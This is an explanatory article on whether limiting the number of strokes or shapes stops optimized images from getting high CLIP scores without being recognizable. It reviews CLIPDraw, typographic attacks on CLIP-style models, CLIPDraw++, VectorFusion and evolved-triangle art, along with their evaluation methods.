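# Do stroke and shape limits stop images from exploiting CLIP scores?

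## How an image is scored against a text, and what a stroke budget limits

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. Together they produce the CLIP score, a number for how well an image matches a text. Programmers use the score to search image collections, rate captions and steer software that makes pictures. Such software starts from a blank or random image and changes it repeatedly to raise the score. The finished image can score higher than a real photograph of the subject even when people see only specks or noise in it.

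One proposed way to stop images from exploiting CLIP scores is to make the program build each image from a limited number of strokes, triangles or other simple shapes, instead of setting pixels freely. This limit is called the stroke budget. In *CLIPDraw*, Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) described a program that draws with curves, and argued that this constraint "biases drawings towards simpler human-recognizable shapes". Whether it does depends on which images the budget prevents the optimizer from making, and on how the score is computed.

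### The CLIP score

CLIP has two networks: an image encoder, which turns an image into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and a text encoder, which does the same for a text. In a widely used version, the image encoder accepts pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and both vectors have 512 numbers. Because the vectors have the same length, a program can compare an image with a text by comparing the directions of their vectors in a shared space.

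Training gives those directions their meaning. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Each training step compares every image in a batch with every text in it, then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones.

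The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image vector v and a text vector c,

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the two lengths leaves only direction to affect the result. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give a numerator of 24 and have lengths of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's values occupy only a narrow part of that range. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative value and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiply the cosine by 2.5 when they report it. Other authors multiply by 100, so published scores are not always on the same scale. Here, "CLIP score" means the cosine without a multiplier.

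On ordinary images, the score matches human judgment fairly well. Hessel and colleagues compared it with about 17,000 expert ratings of captions for photographs. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.51, against 0.45 for SPICE, an older measure that needs human-written reference captions. They also tested it on pairs of captions that differed in one noun, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle", and the true caption scored higher 87% of the time. These tests used only photographs that nobody had altered to raise their CLIP scores. The training data came from the web too, so neither the training nor these tests provide much evidence about how the score behaves on images unlike anything found there, which an optimizer is free to find.

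### Raising the score by changing the image

A program that optimizes an image needs an encoding, which is a set of numbers it can change and a rule that turns them into a picture. In the simplest encoding, the numbers are the pixel values. In a stroke encoding, they are the positions, widths and colors of the strokes, and a rasterizer converts the strokes into pixels. CLIP then scores the image against the text's vector, which stays fixed during optimization.

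With gradients, the program calculates how much a slight increase in each free number would change the score. It moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that raises the score, redraws the image and repeats. For strokes, this requires a differentiable rasterizer, which lets the calculation run back from the pixels to the shapes. Frans and colleagues ran 250 such steps per image when they compared methods.

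An evolution strategy randomly perturbs an image's parameters, scores each version and moves toward those that scored better, so it needs no gradients. *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity* (Tian and Ha, 2021) places colored triangles this way, using an algorithm whose computation per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters. CMA-ES, a better-known alternative, often performs better, but its computation per step grows with the square of that number. A small encoding therefore reduces the computation evolution needs, whether or not it makes the image more legible.

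Both kinds of search optimize only the score, and a search without gradients can still exploit it. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) used CMA-ES, a gradient-free method, to produce images that fool CLIP. The search changed the input to an image generator's decoder rather than changing the pixels directly. Many programs also score randomly cropped or distorted copies of the image, a step called augmentation, which can improve a drawing independently of any stroke budget.

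### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is an image that gets a high score but isn't legible, meaning that people don't recognize its intended subject. Whether an image scores high and whether it is legible are separate questions.

| | Legible | Illegible |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | A successful drawing | An exploit |
| **Low score** | A drawing that the scorer underrates | A failed drawing: the budget was too small to draw the thing |

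The natural way to judge whether a score is high is to compare it with the scores that real pictures of the subject get from the same scorer. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) provide those comparison scores in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, along with a very clear example of an exploit. For each of 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, they started with a white canvas and the text "a photo of a" followed by the category. Their program picked one color value of one pixel at random and replaced it with a random value. It kept the change if the score rose and undid it otherwise. After 50,000 tries, it had changed an average of 0.29% of the values, or about 440 of them.

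The mean score was 0.176 for the white canvas, 0.267 for real photographs and 0.331 for the specked canvases. Of the specked canvases, 94% matched their own caption better than any of the other 999. As angles, the three means are about 80, 75 and 71 degrees, so the white and specked canvases differ by only nine degrees. The specks' effect came from the search, since the same number of random changes left the ranking of the captions near chance.

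Tightening the stroke budget easily produces failed drawings, which are different from exploits. *VectorFusion* (2022), a paper on making vector graphics from text, reports mean CLIP scores for CLIPDraw images at several budgets, including 0.272 with 64 curves and 0.239 with 16. If people cannot read a low-scoring drawing, the budget is too tight, but the drawing has not exploited the scorer. A budget of a single line would eliminate exploits only because no image could score well. A budget counts as a remedy only if images can still score high and those that do are legible.

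### How many numbers the optimizer may change

A 224 by 224 pixel image with three color values per pixel has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 free numbers in its pixel encoding. Shape encodings have far fewer, though the number varies considerably between them.

CLIPDraw, by Frans and colleagues, draws with Bézier curves, which are smooth curves determined by a few control points. Each curve has three to five control points with two coordinates each, a thickness, and four values for red, green, blue and opacity, for a total of 11 to 15 numbers. A triangle in Tian and Ha's program has three corners and four values for color and opacity, or 10 numbers. *CLIPasso*, by Vinker, Pajouheshgar and colleagues, turns photographs into sketches with black strokes of fixed width. Only the four control points of each stroke can move, so each stroke has 8 numbers. In Mihai and Hare's *Learning to Draw* (2021),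 one neural network draws for another with straight black lines. Each line has two end points, or 4 numbers.

| Encoding | Numbers per shape | Shapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3 | 50,176 | 150,528 |
| Triangles (Tian and Ha) | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| CLIPDraw curves | 11 to 15 | 16 | 176 to 240 |
| CLIPasso strokes | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| Straight lines (Mihai and Hare) | 4 | 20 | 80 |

The totals depend on the budget as much as on the shape. CLIPDraw has 2,816 to 3,840 free numbers when it uses 256 curves, as in Frans and colleagues' main comparison. For the triangles, the budget is only an upper limit, because the search can make an unwanted triangle transparent. For the straight lines, training adjusts the weights of the drawing network, which then outputs 80 numbers for each photograph.

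### Why a small budget might help

People who favor stroke budgets tend to conflate several reasons for them, even though those reasons have different implications for which encodings are safe.

A stroke budget might limit exploits by making the search smaller. Each adjustable number gives the optimizer another direction to move in, and 150,528 directions offer many more chances of a meaningless high score than 128 do. If search size is what matters, exploits should become rarer as the count of adjustable numbers falls, regardless of the kind of shape. Twenty straight lines should then be safer than 50 triangles, and 100 adjustable pixel values at fixed places should be as safe as a drawing with 100 adjustable numbers.

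The nearly blank canvases don't settle whether a space of 500 numbers, the size of a 50-triangle picture, has ample room for exploits. The program changed only about 440 values, but it also chose where to make each change. Recording one change takes a row, a column, a color channel and a value, so the finished image holds roughly 1,750 numbers' worth of choices, picked from a much larger set. Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues gives more direct evidence that counting values is not enough. They ran the same search over the same 150,528 values, but started from different canvases. White worked best, black worked partly, and dense random noise almost eliminated the effect, so something besides the number of free values determines whether a search succeeds.

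*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) attributes the uninterpretable results of pixel optimization to image encoders that lack robustness against small adversarial changes. The exploit is therefore partly a fault of the encoder. Restricting the search with a stroke budget may hide that fault, but it cannot make the encoder more robust.

Another argument is that strokes cannot produce fine textures. A stroke covers many pixels at once, so it cannot set neighboring pixels independently to form the fine patterns that raise a score without meaning anything to people. Frans and colleagues made this argument when they wrote that stroke images must capture shapes and outlines "rather than fine-grained textures". On this view, safety depends on how broad the shapes are, not how many there are. Ten thousand broad triangles would be safe despite their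 100,000 free numbers. Fifty movable one-pixel dots would be dangerous, although their positions and colors come to only 250 numbers, about as many as 16 CLIPDraw curves have.

Some evidence supports the texture argument. Gupta and colleagues found that blur, compression, cropping and resizing all break their images. Blur and compression remove fine detail, so the score probably depended on it, though cropping and resizing would also disrupt a pattern that works only in an exact position. The argument is weakened by the fact that shapes can shrink. CLIPDraw can change the thickness of its curves, and when Tian and Ha fitted 200 triangles to a target picture, the search used large triangles for the background and small ones for detailed textures. Many thin or overlapping shapes can therefore restore some of the fine detail that the encoding was supposed to exclude. Frans and colleagues found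 that 256 curves without augmentation scored high and looked like nonsense, so drawing in strokes was not enough to prevent exploitation at that budget.

The remaining reason is that with only a few strokes, the score can come only from the main shapes. A 16-stroke drawing has little room for detail, and Frans and colleagues expected such drawings to "reveal the most basic forms that make up a visual concept". This assumes that a handful of strokes that raises CLIP's score for "horse" also looks like a horse to people. If that is right, higher-scoring drawings should be more legible on small budgets, with the link weakening as the budget grows, and recognizers unrelated to CLIP should also identify the small-budget drawings. The assumption would be wrong if CLIP responded strongly to some simple arrangement of lines that means nothing to a person. A small budget would then only make the exploit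 simpler. This is a real possibility, since Gupta and colleagues mention earlier attacks on image classifiers that also changed very little of the image.

### How to check whether a drawing is legible

Because the optimizer raises the score, a high score does not prove that the drawing is good. The cases use three other checks: people name the image, a model that took no part in the optimization (a held-out scorer) scores it, and an unrelated classifier labels it.

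Asking people is the closest test of legibility, but their answers depend heavily on the choices they are given. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 evolved patterns that a classifier had mistaken for familiar objects. For each pattern, people chose between the classifier's label and a random one. They picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Judged by that figure alone, a set of exploits would seem fairly legible.

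Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that how often people agreed with the classifier depended heavily on the wrong answers offered. The classifier labeled one pattern, a bright orange curve, "volcano". They offered people that label alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which share that feature. Over ten patterns with four options each, agreement was 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they shared the pattern's features, with chance at 25%. They also recalculated the results of a test in which Zhou and Firestone offered all 48 labels at once, and found a mean agreement of about 10%, against 2% for guessing. People used color and curvature to rule out poor options, without recognizing the object.

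The same doubt applies to favorable results for stroke drawings. White (2019), in *Shared Visual Abstractions*, optimized ink prints against image classifiers and asked 12 students to match pairs of prints to a word. All 12 got every answer right, but the options were chicken, tripod, cabbage and starfish, whose outlines differ so much that a vague resemblance would be enough. Results from people are stronger evidence when the options are similar, and strongest when people name the image without a list.

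A held-out scorer takes less effort than a survey and catches exploits that depend on the quirks of one model. The nearly blank canvases are an example, since Gupta and colleagues found that they transfer poorly even between CLIP versions that divide the image into patches of different sizes. But a held-out scorer can miss a weakness that both models share. *VectorFusion* calls CLIPDraw's scores "artificially high" because the program optimizes CLIP directly, and therefore adds a second measurement with OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on different data. CLIPDraw had the highest mean score under OpenCLIP, 0.317, and no other method exceeded 0.293, although the paper describes CLIPDraw's drawings as messy. The held-out score cannot show whether the drawings really contain what the captions describe or whether both models overrate the same kind of mess. White's print of a tick, optimized against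 six classifiers, also scored high on seven others, but all thirteen were trained on ImageNet.

An unrelated classifier's training differs more from the scorer's, so the two are less likely to share a weakness. But it can reject good drawings, because it is limited to a fixed list of categories and the style of its training images, and may mislabel a legible sketch in another style. Vinker and colleagues used all three checks on their 32-stroke sketches. People chose the right category 99% of the time, from five named categories and "None". A second CLIP model was right for 91% of the sketches but only 75% of human sketches, which suggests a bias toward drawings made with CLIP's help. That model had also guided the placement of the first strokes, so it was not fully held out. ResNet34, an image classifier trained on human sketches in 125 categories, was right for 98% of the human sketches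 and 63% of the program's. The survey used a smaller set of animals and offered far fewer options than the classifier had, so differences between human and machine recognition can explain only part of the gap between 99% and 63%.

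## CLIPDraw: curves optimized to match a caption

CLIPDraw makes a drawing for a caption by adjusting colored curves until CLIP gives the drawing a high score. Frans and colleagues released it in June 2021, five months after CLIP, and published a revised version of their paper in 2022. The two CLIP networks stay fixed, so CLIPDraw needs no training, and a typical graphics processor finishes a drawing in about a minute. Several later programs build on CLIPDraw.

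### How the program draws

The user supplies a caption and chooses the number of curves, the number of distorted copies and the number of steps. Frans and colleagues describe this procedure:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a vector.
2. The program scatters random Bézier curves over a white canvas.
3. A differentiable rasterizer turns the curves into pixels.
4. The program copies the picture several times. It shifts the perspective of each copy at random, then crops a random part and resizes it.
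5. CLIP's image encoder turns each copy into a vector. The program adds up the cosines between these vectors and the caption's vector, and reverses the sign to get a loss, a number that should become as low as possible.
6. The program moves every control point, thickness and color slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then returns to step 3.

For D copies, the loss is

loss(θ) = − [cos(v₁, c) + cos(v₂, c) + … + cos(v_D, c)], where vᵢ = E(Tᵢ(R(θ)))

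Here θ stands for all the numbers that describe the curves, R for the rasterizer, Tᵢ for the random distortion of copy i, E for the image encoder and c for the caption's vector. The number of curves and the number of control points in each stay fixed throughout a run. The program therefore cannot add curves, but it can hide an unhelpful one by making it transparent.

The program picks new distortions at every step, so with 8 copies and 250 steps, CLIP scores 2,000 views of the developing drawing. A faint pattern that raises the score only when each pixel sits in an exact place adds little to the total, because the next crop shifts or stretches it, while a large shape keeps its effect in most views. Frans and colleagues wrote that without such distortions, programs of this kind often produce images that meet the numerical goal but people cannot recognize. They also tried other kinds of distortion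 and noticed no difference in the drawings.

### Curves and augmentation compared

Frans and colleagues credited both the curves and the augmentation for the recognizable drawings. They wrote in their discussion that the restriction to curves "biases towards sketches of human-recognizable concepts" and, under limitations, that "simple image augmentation is enough to unlock the robustness of CLIP representation". If the curves are enough on their own, drawings should stay recognizable without augmentation, and if augmentation is enough, it should produce recognizable pictures from pixels too.

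The 2021 version of the paper compares four methods, running each for 250 steps. CLIPDraw uses 256 curves and 8 distorted copies. Pixel optimization uses the same distortions but adjusts the color values of a 224 by 224 image. The third method adjusts the input of BigGAN, a network that generates images resembling photographs. The fourth is CLIPDraw with 256 curves but no distortions.

CLIPDraw produced recognizable doodles, often with several versions of the subject in one picture. Pixel optimization, even with augmentation, produced interesting textures but did not compose them into shapes. BigGAN's pictures looked more natural, but they tended to show a single object and failed on captions unlike anything in its training data. Without augmentation, CLIPDraw produced high-scoring nonsense, so restricting images to curves was not enough to prevent exploits.

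| Encoding | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 curves | Recognizable drawings | High scores, but nonsense to people |
| Pixels | Textures without composed shapes | No run |
| 16 curves | The Eiffel Tower as a few straight lines | No run |

The missing test that matters most for stroke budgets is 16 curves without augmentation. The nonsense drawings had 256 curves, which is a loose budget. If a tight budget prevents exploits by itself, 16 curves without augmentation should give either legible drawings or low scores. We can't tell from this experiment, because the 16-curve drawings also used augmentation.

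In the 2022 version, Frans and colleagues added scores for seven captions and a fifth method, based on VQGAN, another image generator. They made ten drawings per caption from different random starts and scored each on 64 distorted copies. CLIPDraw's averages ran from 0.376 for "A drawing of a cat" to 0.507 for a watercolor of a fire truck. BigGAN's ran from 0.311 to 0.379 and VQGAN's from 0.358 to 0.457. CLIPDraw's drawings optimized without augmentation averaged only 0.215 to 0.325, so the high scores they reached during optimization fell when the drawings were distorted. Cropping and resizing also lowered the scores of Gupta and colleagues' nearly blank canvases.

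These figures favor CLIPDraw, because the program optimizes almost the same quantity that the test measures. They also omit the unaugmented drawings' scores on undistorted images, so they don't show how large the exploit was. The pixel column looks unreliable, because five of its seven entries are identical, at 0.385 with a spread of 0.009, and the other two each repeat an entry from another column. The case against pixels therefore rests on the pictures and on runs of 250 steps. Pixels might have formed shapes in longer runs. Frans and colleagues did not survey anyone, so "recognizable" and "nonsense" are their own judgments.

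### The Eiffel Tower with more and fewer strokes

Frans and colleagues drew "The Eiffel Tower" with different numbers of strokes. With 16, the tower is a few straight lines. With 32 and 64, it begins to look three-dimensional, with a square base and triangular scaffolding. More strokes add details to the tower, then background colors and complex lighting.

The series fits the idea that a small budget forces the program to draw the main shapes. But it covers only one caption, and Frans and colleagues judged the results by eye, knowing what each drawing was meant to show. They also wrote that they picked most of the paper's examples to illustrate the behavior they were discussing. The tower is also an easy subject because it has a distinctive outline and consists largely of straight beams. A harder test would be to use 16 strokes to draw a horse that can be told from a donkey. Vinker and colleagues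 later used that number of strokes to compare CLIPDraw with CLIPasso.

*VectorFusion* includes a similar series of a teapot and a pumpkin drawn with 16, 64 and 128 shapes, and the drawings with fewer shapes are again simpler and flatter. These drawings were guided by an image generator instead of CLIP, so the link between budget and detail does not depend on the scorer. Neither series shows that a small budget prevents exploits, because neither includes a high-scoring drawing that people failed to recognize.

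### Writing the caption into the picture

The optimizer can also raise the score by writing words from the caption. Frans and colleagues found letters resembling "Yeti" in the top right corner of the drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie". In the drawing for "Third Eye", both words appear in many places, and the drawing for "Hashtag" repeats that word many times. For the caption "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?", the program drew a smiling face followed by letters resembling "CLIPDRAW".

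Frans and colleagues tried to discourage this with a negative prompt, which is a text that the drawing should not match. For "Hashtag", they used the negative prompt "Words and text" with a weight of 0.3, so the program in effect maximized

cos(v, "Hashtag") − 0.3 × cos(v, "Words and text")

where v is the drawing's vector. Starting from the same random curves, the program then drew fewer words and added faces of the kind people post on social media. The method was unreliable, however. Many negative prompts had a negligible effect, and the researchers could not find one that improved drawings in general. They had hoped that "a low-quality drawing" would do so.

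A stroke budget does little to keep words out of the image. In capital letters, "YETI" takes only nine straight strokes: two for the Y, four for the E, two for the T and one for the I. That fits easily into a budget of 16, which may not be enough for a convincing yeti. A large word needs few adjustable numbers and no fine texture, and it consists entirely of main shapes, so the restrictions that are supposed to make a small budget safe don't exclude it. Augmentation doesn't reliably remove it either, because large letters stay readable in many crops and from many angles.

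Written words also make it harder to define an exploit. Someone asked to name the subject of a picture containing the word "YETI" will probably answer "yeti", so a survey could count the picture as legible even if it doesn't show a yeti. A fair test of drawing ability needs a separate rule about text. Hidden text became an issue again in a 2025 vector drawing contest.

### How strongly CLIP responds to writing

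Three months before CLIPDraw appeared, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) described units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same subject in pictures and in writing. One unit responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". When the researchers put a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this kind of trick, which needs only pen and paper, a typographic attack.

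Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect on a much larger scale. They took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, they also made a copy of each photograph with the word painted over. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. CLIP-style models chose the label with the higher cosine similarity to the image, and chat models answered a question with two options.

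| Model | Correct with the word painted over | Correct with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 (OpenAI) | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| OpenCLIP bigG/14 | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Across 99 CLIP-style models, visible words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. OpenAI's L/14 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose the written word more often than the object. Westerhoff and colleagues found no link between model size and resistance to the attack. Training data mattered much more. Models with the same B/16 architecture got between 68% and 92% right, depending on their training images. Larger notes also lowered accuracy more. This matters for drawing programs, which can make letters as large as the canvas.

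More recent tests show that widely used OpenCLIP models still have this weakness. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. The H/14 model correctly classified 83.8% of ordinary photographs, but only 39.4% to 56.6% of the images in four collections with misleading words. These collections contain different images from the ordinary set, so the comparison measures the effect of the words less exactly than the paired photographs in *SCAM* do.

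According to Liu and colleagues, CLIP learned both to recognize objects and to read through its training on matching images with texts. They traced reading to particular attention heads, which are parallel parts of the network that combine information from different areas of an image. When they suppressed those heads in H/14, its accuracy on one collection of objects with sticky notes rose from 39.4% to 86.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only half a percentage point. This repair changes the scorer itself, whereas a stroke budget leaves its weakness in place.

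They also replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes and ranked the heads by how strongly each responded. The ranking was close to the one for real words, with a correlation of 0.79 on H/14 and 0.98 on the smaller B/16. The heads seem to detect anything that looks like writing. CLIPDraw's imperfect letters may therefore activate them too, although the experiment does not show that a scribble raises the score for any particular caption.

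These tests show that writing can outweigh a clearly visible object, which makes it a plausible shortcut for an optimizer. But they all use words that contradict the picture, while the words in CLIPDraw agree with the caption. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how much a written word adds to a drawing's score.

### Checking CLIPDraw with a second CLIP model

*VectorFusion* (Jain, Xie and Abbeel) compares CLIPDraw with methods based on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from captions. The paper uses 128 captions, gives each drawing program 64 shapes, and scores the results with OpenAI's CLIP L/14 and with OpenCLIP H/14.

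Their main measure is retrieval precision, the percentage of pictures for which a model scores the picture's own caption highest out of all 128. The table below gives this percentage for both models, along with the mean CLIP score from H/14.

| Method | Precision, L/14 | Precision, H/14 | Mean score, H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDraw | 85.2% | 77.3% | 0.317 |
| VectorFusion from random shapes | 76.6% | 69.5% | 0.285 |
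| VectorFusion from a traced picture | 78.1% | 78.1% | 0.293 |
| Stable Diffusion, one picture | 67.2% | 69.5% | 0.267 |
| Stable Diffusion, best of four pictures | 81.3% | 80.5% | 0.282 |

CLIPDraw's precision falls by 7.9 points when H/14 replaces L/14. The precision of VectorFusion from random shapes falls by 7.1 points, even though that method does not optimize a CLIP score. With 128 captions, these declines correspond to ten and nine drawings, and a difference of one drawing is far too small to attribute to CLIPDraw exploiting its scorer.

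L/14 and H/14 may both be held-out scorers in this comparison. Frans and colleagues describe vectors of 512 numbers, whereas L/14 produces vectors of 768, so CLIPDraw probably optimized its drawings against a smaller CLIP model. L/14 and H/14 would still differ in how closely they resemble that model, since OpenAI trained it and L/14 but not H/14.

The mean scores don't show a model-specific exploit either. CLIPDraw scores higher than VectorFusion started from random shapes, by 0.029 under L/14 and 0.032 under H/14. If the lead came from a peculiarity of OpenAI's models, it should have shrunk under H/14. Jain, Xie and Abbeel describe CLIPDraw's drawings as messy, but the drawings may still be recognizable, so the high scores may be partly deserved. The paper has no survey that could settle the question.

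Agreement between two CLIP models is weak evidence of legibility because they give high scores to similar images. For the "best of four" row, Jain and colleagues generated four ordinary pictures per caption and used another CLIP model, B/16, to select the best match. This raised precision by 14.1 points when measured with L/14 and by 11 points with H/14. The agreement was probably useful here because the pictures came from a generator and nobody had optimized them against CLIP, but two models could just as easily make the same mistake on an optimized drawing.

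One mistake they could share is giving too much weight to written words in an image. In Westerhoff and colleagues' test, OpenCLIP H/14 was right for only 63% of the photographs with visible words. If CLIPDraw writes part of a caption in a drawing, H/14 is likely to give the drawing a higher score for the letters too. *VectorFusion* does not report how many of the 128 drawings contain writing, so how much this contributes to CLIPDraw's lead is unknown.

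### Drawing with lines, circles and semicircles

CLIPDraw++, originally named CLIPDrawX, restricts the kinds of shapes as well as their number. Mathur, Marjit and colleagues (2023) replaced the free curves with straight lines, circles and semicircles, arguing that Bézier curves can take on far more forms than a meaningful sketch needs.

A line has two control points, a semicircle three and a circle four. The optimizer can move these points and change each shape's opacity, so the three shapes have 5, 7 and 9 adjustable numbers. Width and color stay fixed. Because the control points can move, the shapes are less restricted than their names suggest. Mathur and colleagues describe circles as the most flexible of the three and show drawings that use them for trees.

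The number of shapes depends on the caption. An image generator first makes a picture for the caption, and the program records which areas the generator associates with a chosen word. It samples 32 points from those areas and places shapes in every 32 by 32 pixel square that contains a point. The paper gives two numbers of shapes per square, three and nine, so the maximum is either 96 or 288 shapes. The higher figure exceeds the 256 curves in CLIPDraw's main comparison.

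CLIPDraw++ differs from CLIPDraw in several other ways:

- It compares the drawing with the generated picture as well as with the caption. CLIP measures both similarities, and the picture has a weight of 0.9 against 0.6 for the caption.
- It leaves out a random selection of shapes at each step, so that no shape can remain useless while others do the work.
- It starts with faint shapes and removes those that stay too faint.
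- It runs for 1,000 steps and uses 4 distorted copies.

Any of these changes could make the drawings clearer, so comparing the complete programs cannot isolate the effect of restricting drawings to simple shapes. Mathur and colleagues tested this more directly by putting Bézier curves back and keeping the other changes. The resulting drawings looked noisier and had lower CLIP scores than those made with simple shapes.

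That result supports using simple shapes, but for a different reason from the one behind stroke budgets. If free curves had allowed more exploitation, their drawings should have scored higher while looking worse, but they scored lower. Mathur and colleagues suggest that curves make the optimization harder, so simple shapes may have helped the program find good drawings instead of blocking bad ones. The evidence is a few examples, with no survey of viewers.

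They also varied the number of shapes in each square. Drawings with very few shapes were abstract, and using three or four of each kind added detail. Adding more slowed optimization and did not reliably improve the result. Some captions failed regardless of the number of shapes. In the sketch for "An angry woman staring at coworker", the woman may not look angry, and a "tiny mechanical clock" has no clear mechanical parts. These failures to draw the subject do not show that the program exploited CLIP.

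Mathur and colleagues also scored the drawings with BLIP, an image-text model outside the CLIP family, which provides a more informative check on the original CLIPDraw. On their CLIP measure, CLIPDraw scored 0.311 and VectorFusion 0.295. On BLIP, CLIPDraw scored only 0.261 and VectorFusion 0.389. CLIPDraw++ scored highest on both measures, with 0.337 and 0.422. CLIPDraw had still scored higher than VectorFusion when the drawings were evaluated with OpenCLIP H/14.

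The reversal suggests, but doesn't prove, that CLIP models score something in CLIPDraw's drawings too highly. BLIP may simply give higher scores to the cleaner style of pictures guided by an image generator. Mathur and colleagues also ran each program with its original settings, so the stroke budgets differed. Even so, scoring with BLIP, which belongs to a different model family, revealed a difference that scoring with a second CLIP model had not.

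### From CLIP scores to image generators

Since 2022, many programs that draw from text have replaced or supplemented direct CLIP optimization with guidance from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove random noise from pictures. *VectorFusion* uses one such model, Stable Diffusion, to correct a drawing with a method called score distillation.

At each step, the program renders the shapes, distorts the picture as CLIPDraw does and adds random noise to a compressed version of it. The diffusion model receives the noisy version and the caption, and predicts the noise. The difference between the predicted noise and the noise that the program added indicates how the picture should change. In simplified form, the gradient is

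∇θ = average of w(t) × (ε̂ − ε) × ∂x/∂θ

Here ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the predicted noise, and w(t) is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The last term describes how the compressed picture x changes as the shapes' numbers, θ, change. The rasterizer makes this term possible to calculate, as it does in CLIPDraw.

CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and a few strong clues can be enough for a match. A diffusion model was trained to reconstruct whole images, so its corrections also depend on whether the rest of the image looks plausible. This makes it less likely to favor specks or scattered letters, though it can still make mistakes and inherits the biases of its training data. It also needs more computation per step than CLIP.

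Jain, Xie and Abbeel compared CLIP-guided and diffusion-guided drawings by eye and judged the diffusion-guided ones to be much clearer and cleaner. Those drawings had 64 shapes, fewer than the CLIP-guided ones, which may explain part of the improvement. The kind of shape may matter too, because VectorFusion fills closed outlines while CLIPDraw draws strokes. VectorFusion also penalizes outlines that cross themselves and replaces shapes that become tiny or transparent.

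CLIP has kept a smaller role in these programs. VectorFusion can use it to choose the best of several starting pictures, and CLIPDraw++ still optimizes CLIP similarity alongside its generated picture. More recently, researchers have trained language models to write vector graphics as code, sometimes using an image-text score as the reward.

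## Evolved triangles: art made by evolution strategies and CLIP

Tian and Ha use an evolution strategy, instead of CLIPDraw's gradients, to raise the CLIP score of a picture made of transparent triangles. They ran it with 10 to 200 triangles, both to raise the CLIP score and to copy a given picture. Comparing the two tasks helps separate the effect of the shape limit from that of the scorer.

### How the triangles evolve

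Each triangle has 10 adjustable numbers, and most of the published examples use 50 triangles. The user chooses the number of triangles and writes a caption, which can be a single word such as "Self" or a full sentence. The program then runs for 2,000 steps with the CLIP score as its fitness, the quantity that an evolutionary search tries to raise.

The search method is an evolution strategy called PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration). It works with an optimizer named ClipUp, which has nothing to do with CLIP: the name is short for "clipped updates". Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020), in *ClipUp*, combined the two to train controllers for simulated walking robots. With triangles, each step works as follows:

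1. The program makes pairs of nearby pictures. One picture in each pair adds a random change δ to the current numbers θ, and the other subtracts the same change.
2. CLIP scores every picture.
3. The program estimates the direction in which the score f rises fastest:

g = average of ½ [f(θ + δ) − f(θ − δ)] × δ

4. ClipUp scales g to a fixed length and adds it to 90% of the previous movement. If the result exceeds a maximum length, ClipUp shortens it. The program then moves θ by that amount.

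For example, if a picture scores better with a corner shifted right than left, that pair pushes the corner to the right. The search needs only the scores, so the renderer can be any program that draws triangles. But g estimates the same kind of gradient that CLIPDraw calculates, so an evolution strategy can also move toward images that exploit CLIP scores.

The random changes might still offer some protection. PGPE averages over them, so it follows the average score of many similar pictures. A pattern that raises the score only when every corner is in an exact place adds little to that average. The search that produced Gupta and colleagues' nearly blank canvases did not average in this way. The protection may weaken during a run, since PGPE also adjusts the size of its random changes.

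### Safeguards besides the number of triangles

Tian and Ha found that the program needed three further choices to work reasonably well.

Like CLIPDraw, the program scores several random crops of each picture and averages the results. Cropping can expose an exploit. When Gupta and colleagues cropped 64 of their specked canvases to the central 90%, the mean score fell from 0.336 to 0.202, and the share that matched their own caption better than any other fell from 94% to 5%. However, the search that made those canvases did not use crops. An optimizer that uses crops from the start can search for patterns that still score well when cropped.

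The program puts random noise behind the triangles instead of a plain color. This keeps blank space from contributing to the score and hides small isolated marks. When Gupta and colleagues started their search from dense noise, the mean score rose only from 0.156 to 0.165, and 0.1% of the images matched their own caption best, compared with 35% when the search started from a black canvas. But their search changed one color value at a time, and noise hides such a change much more easily than it hides a triangle that covers thousands of pixels.

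The program also caps each triangle's opacity at 0.1. Tian and Ha chose the cap to stop triangles in front from hiding those behind. As a side effect, it rules out strong specks and makes written words harder to produce, because a single thin triangle leaves only a faint line. With the usual rule for blending colors, k overlapping triangles at maximum opacity leave 0.9ᵏ of the background visible, which is 90% for one triangle, 35% for ten and 0.5% for fifty.

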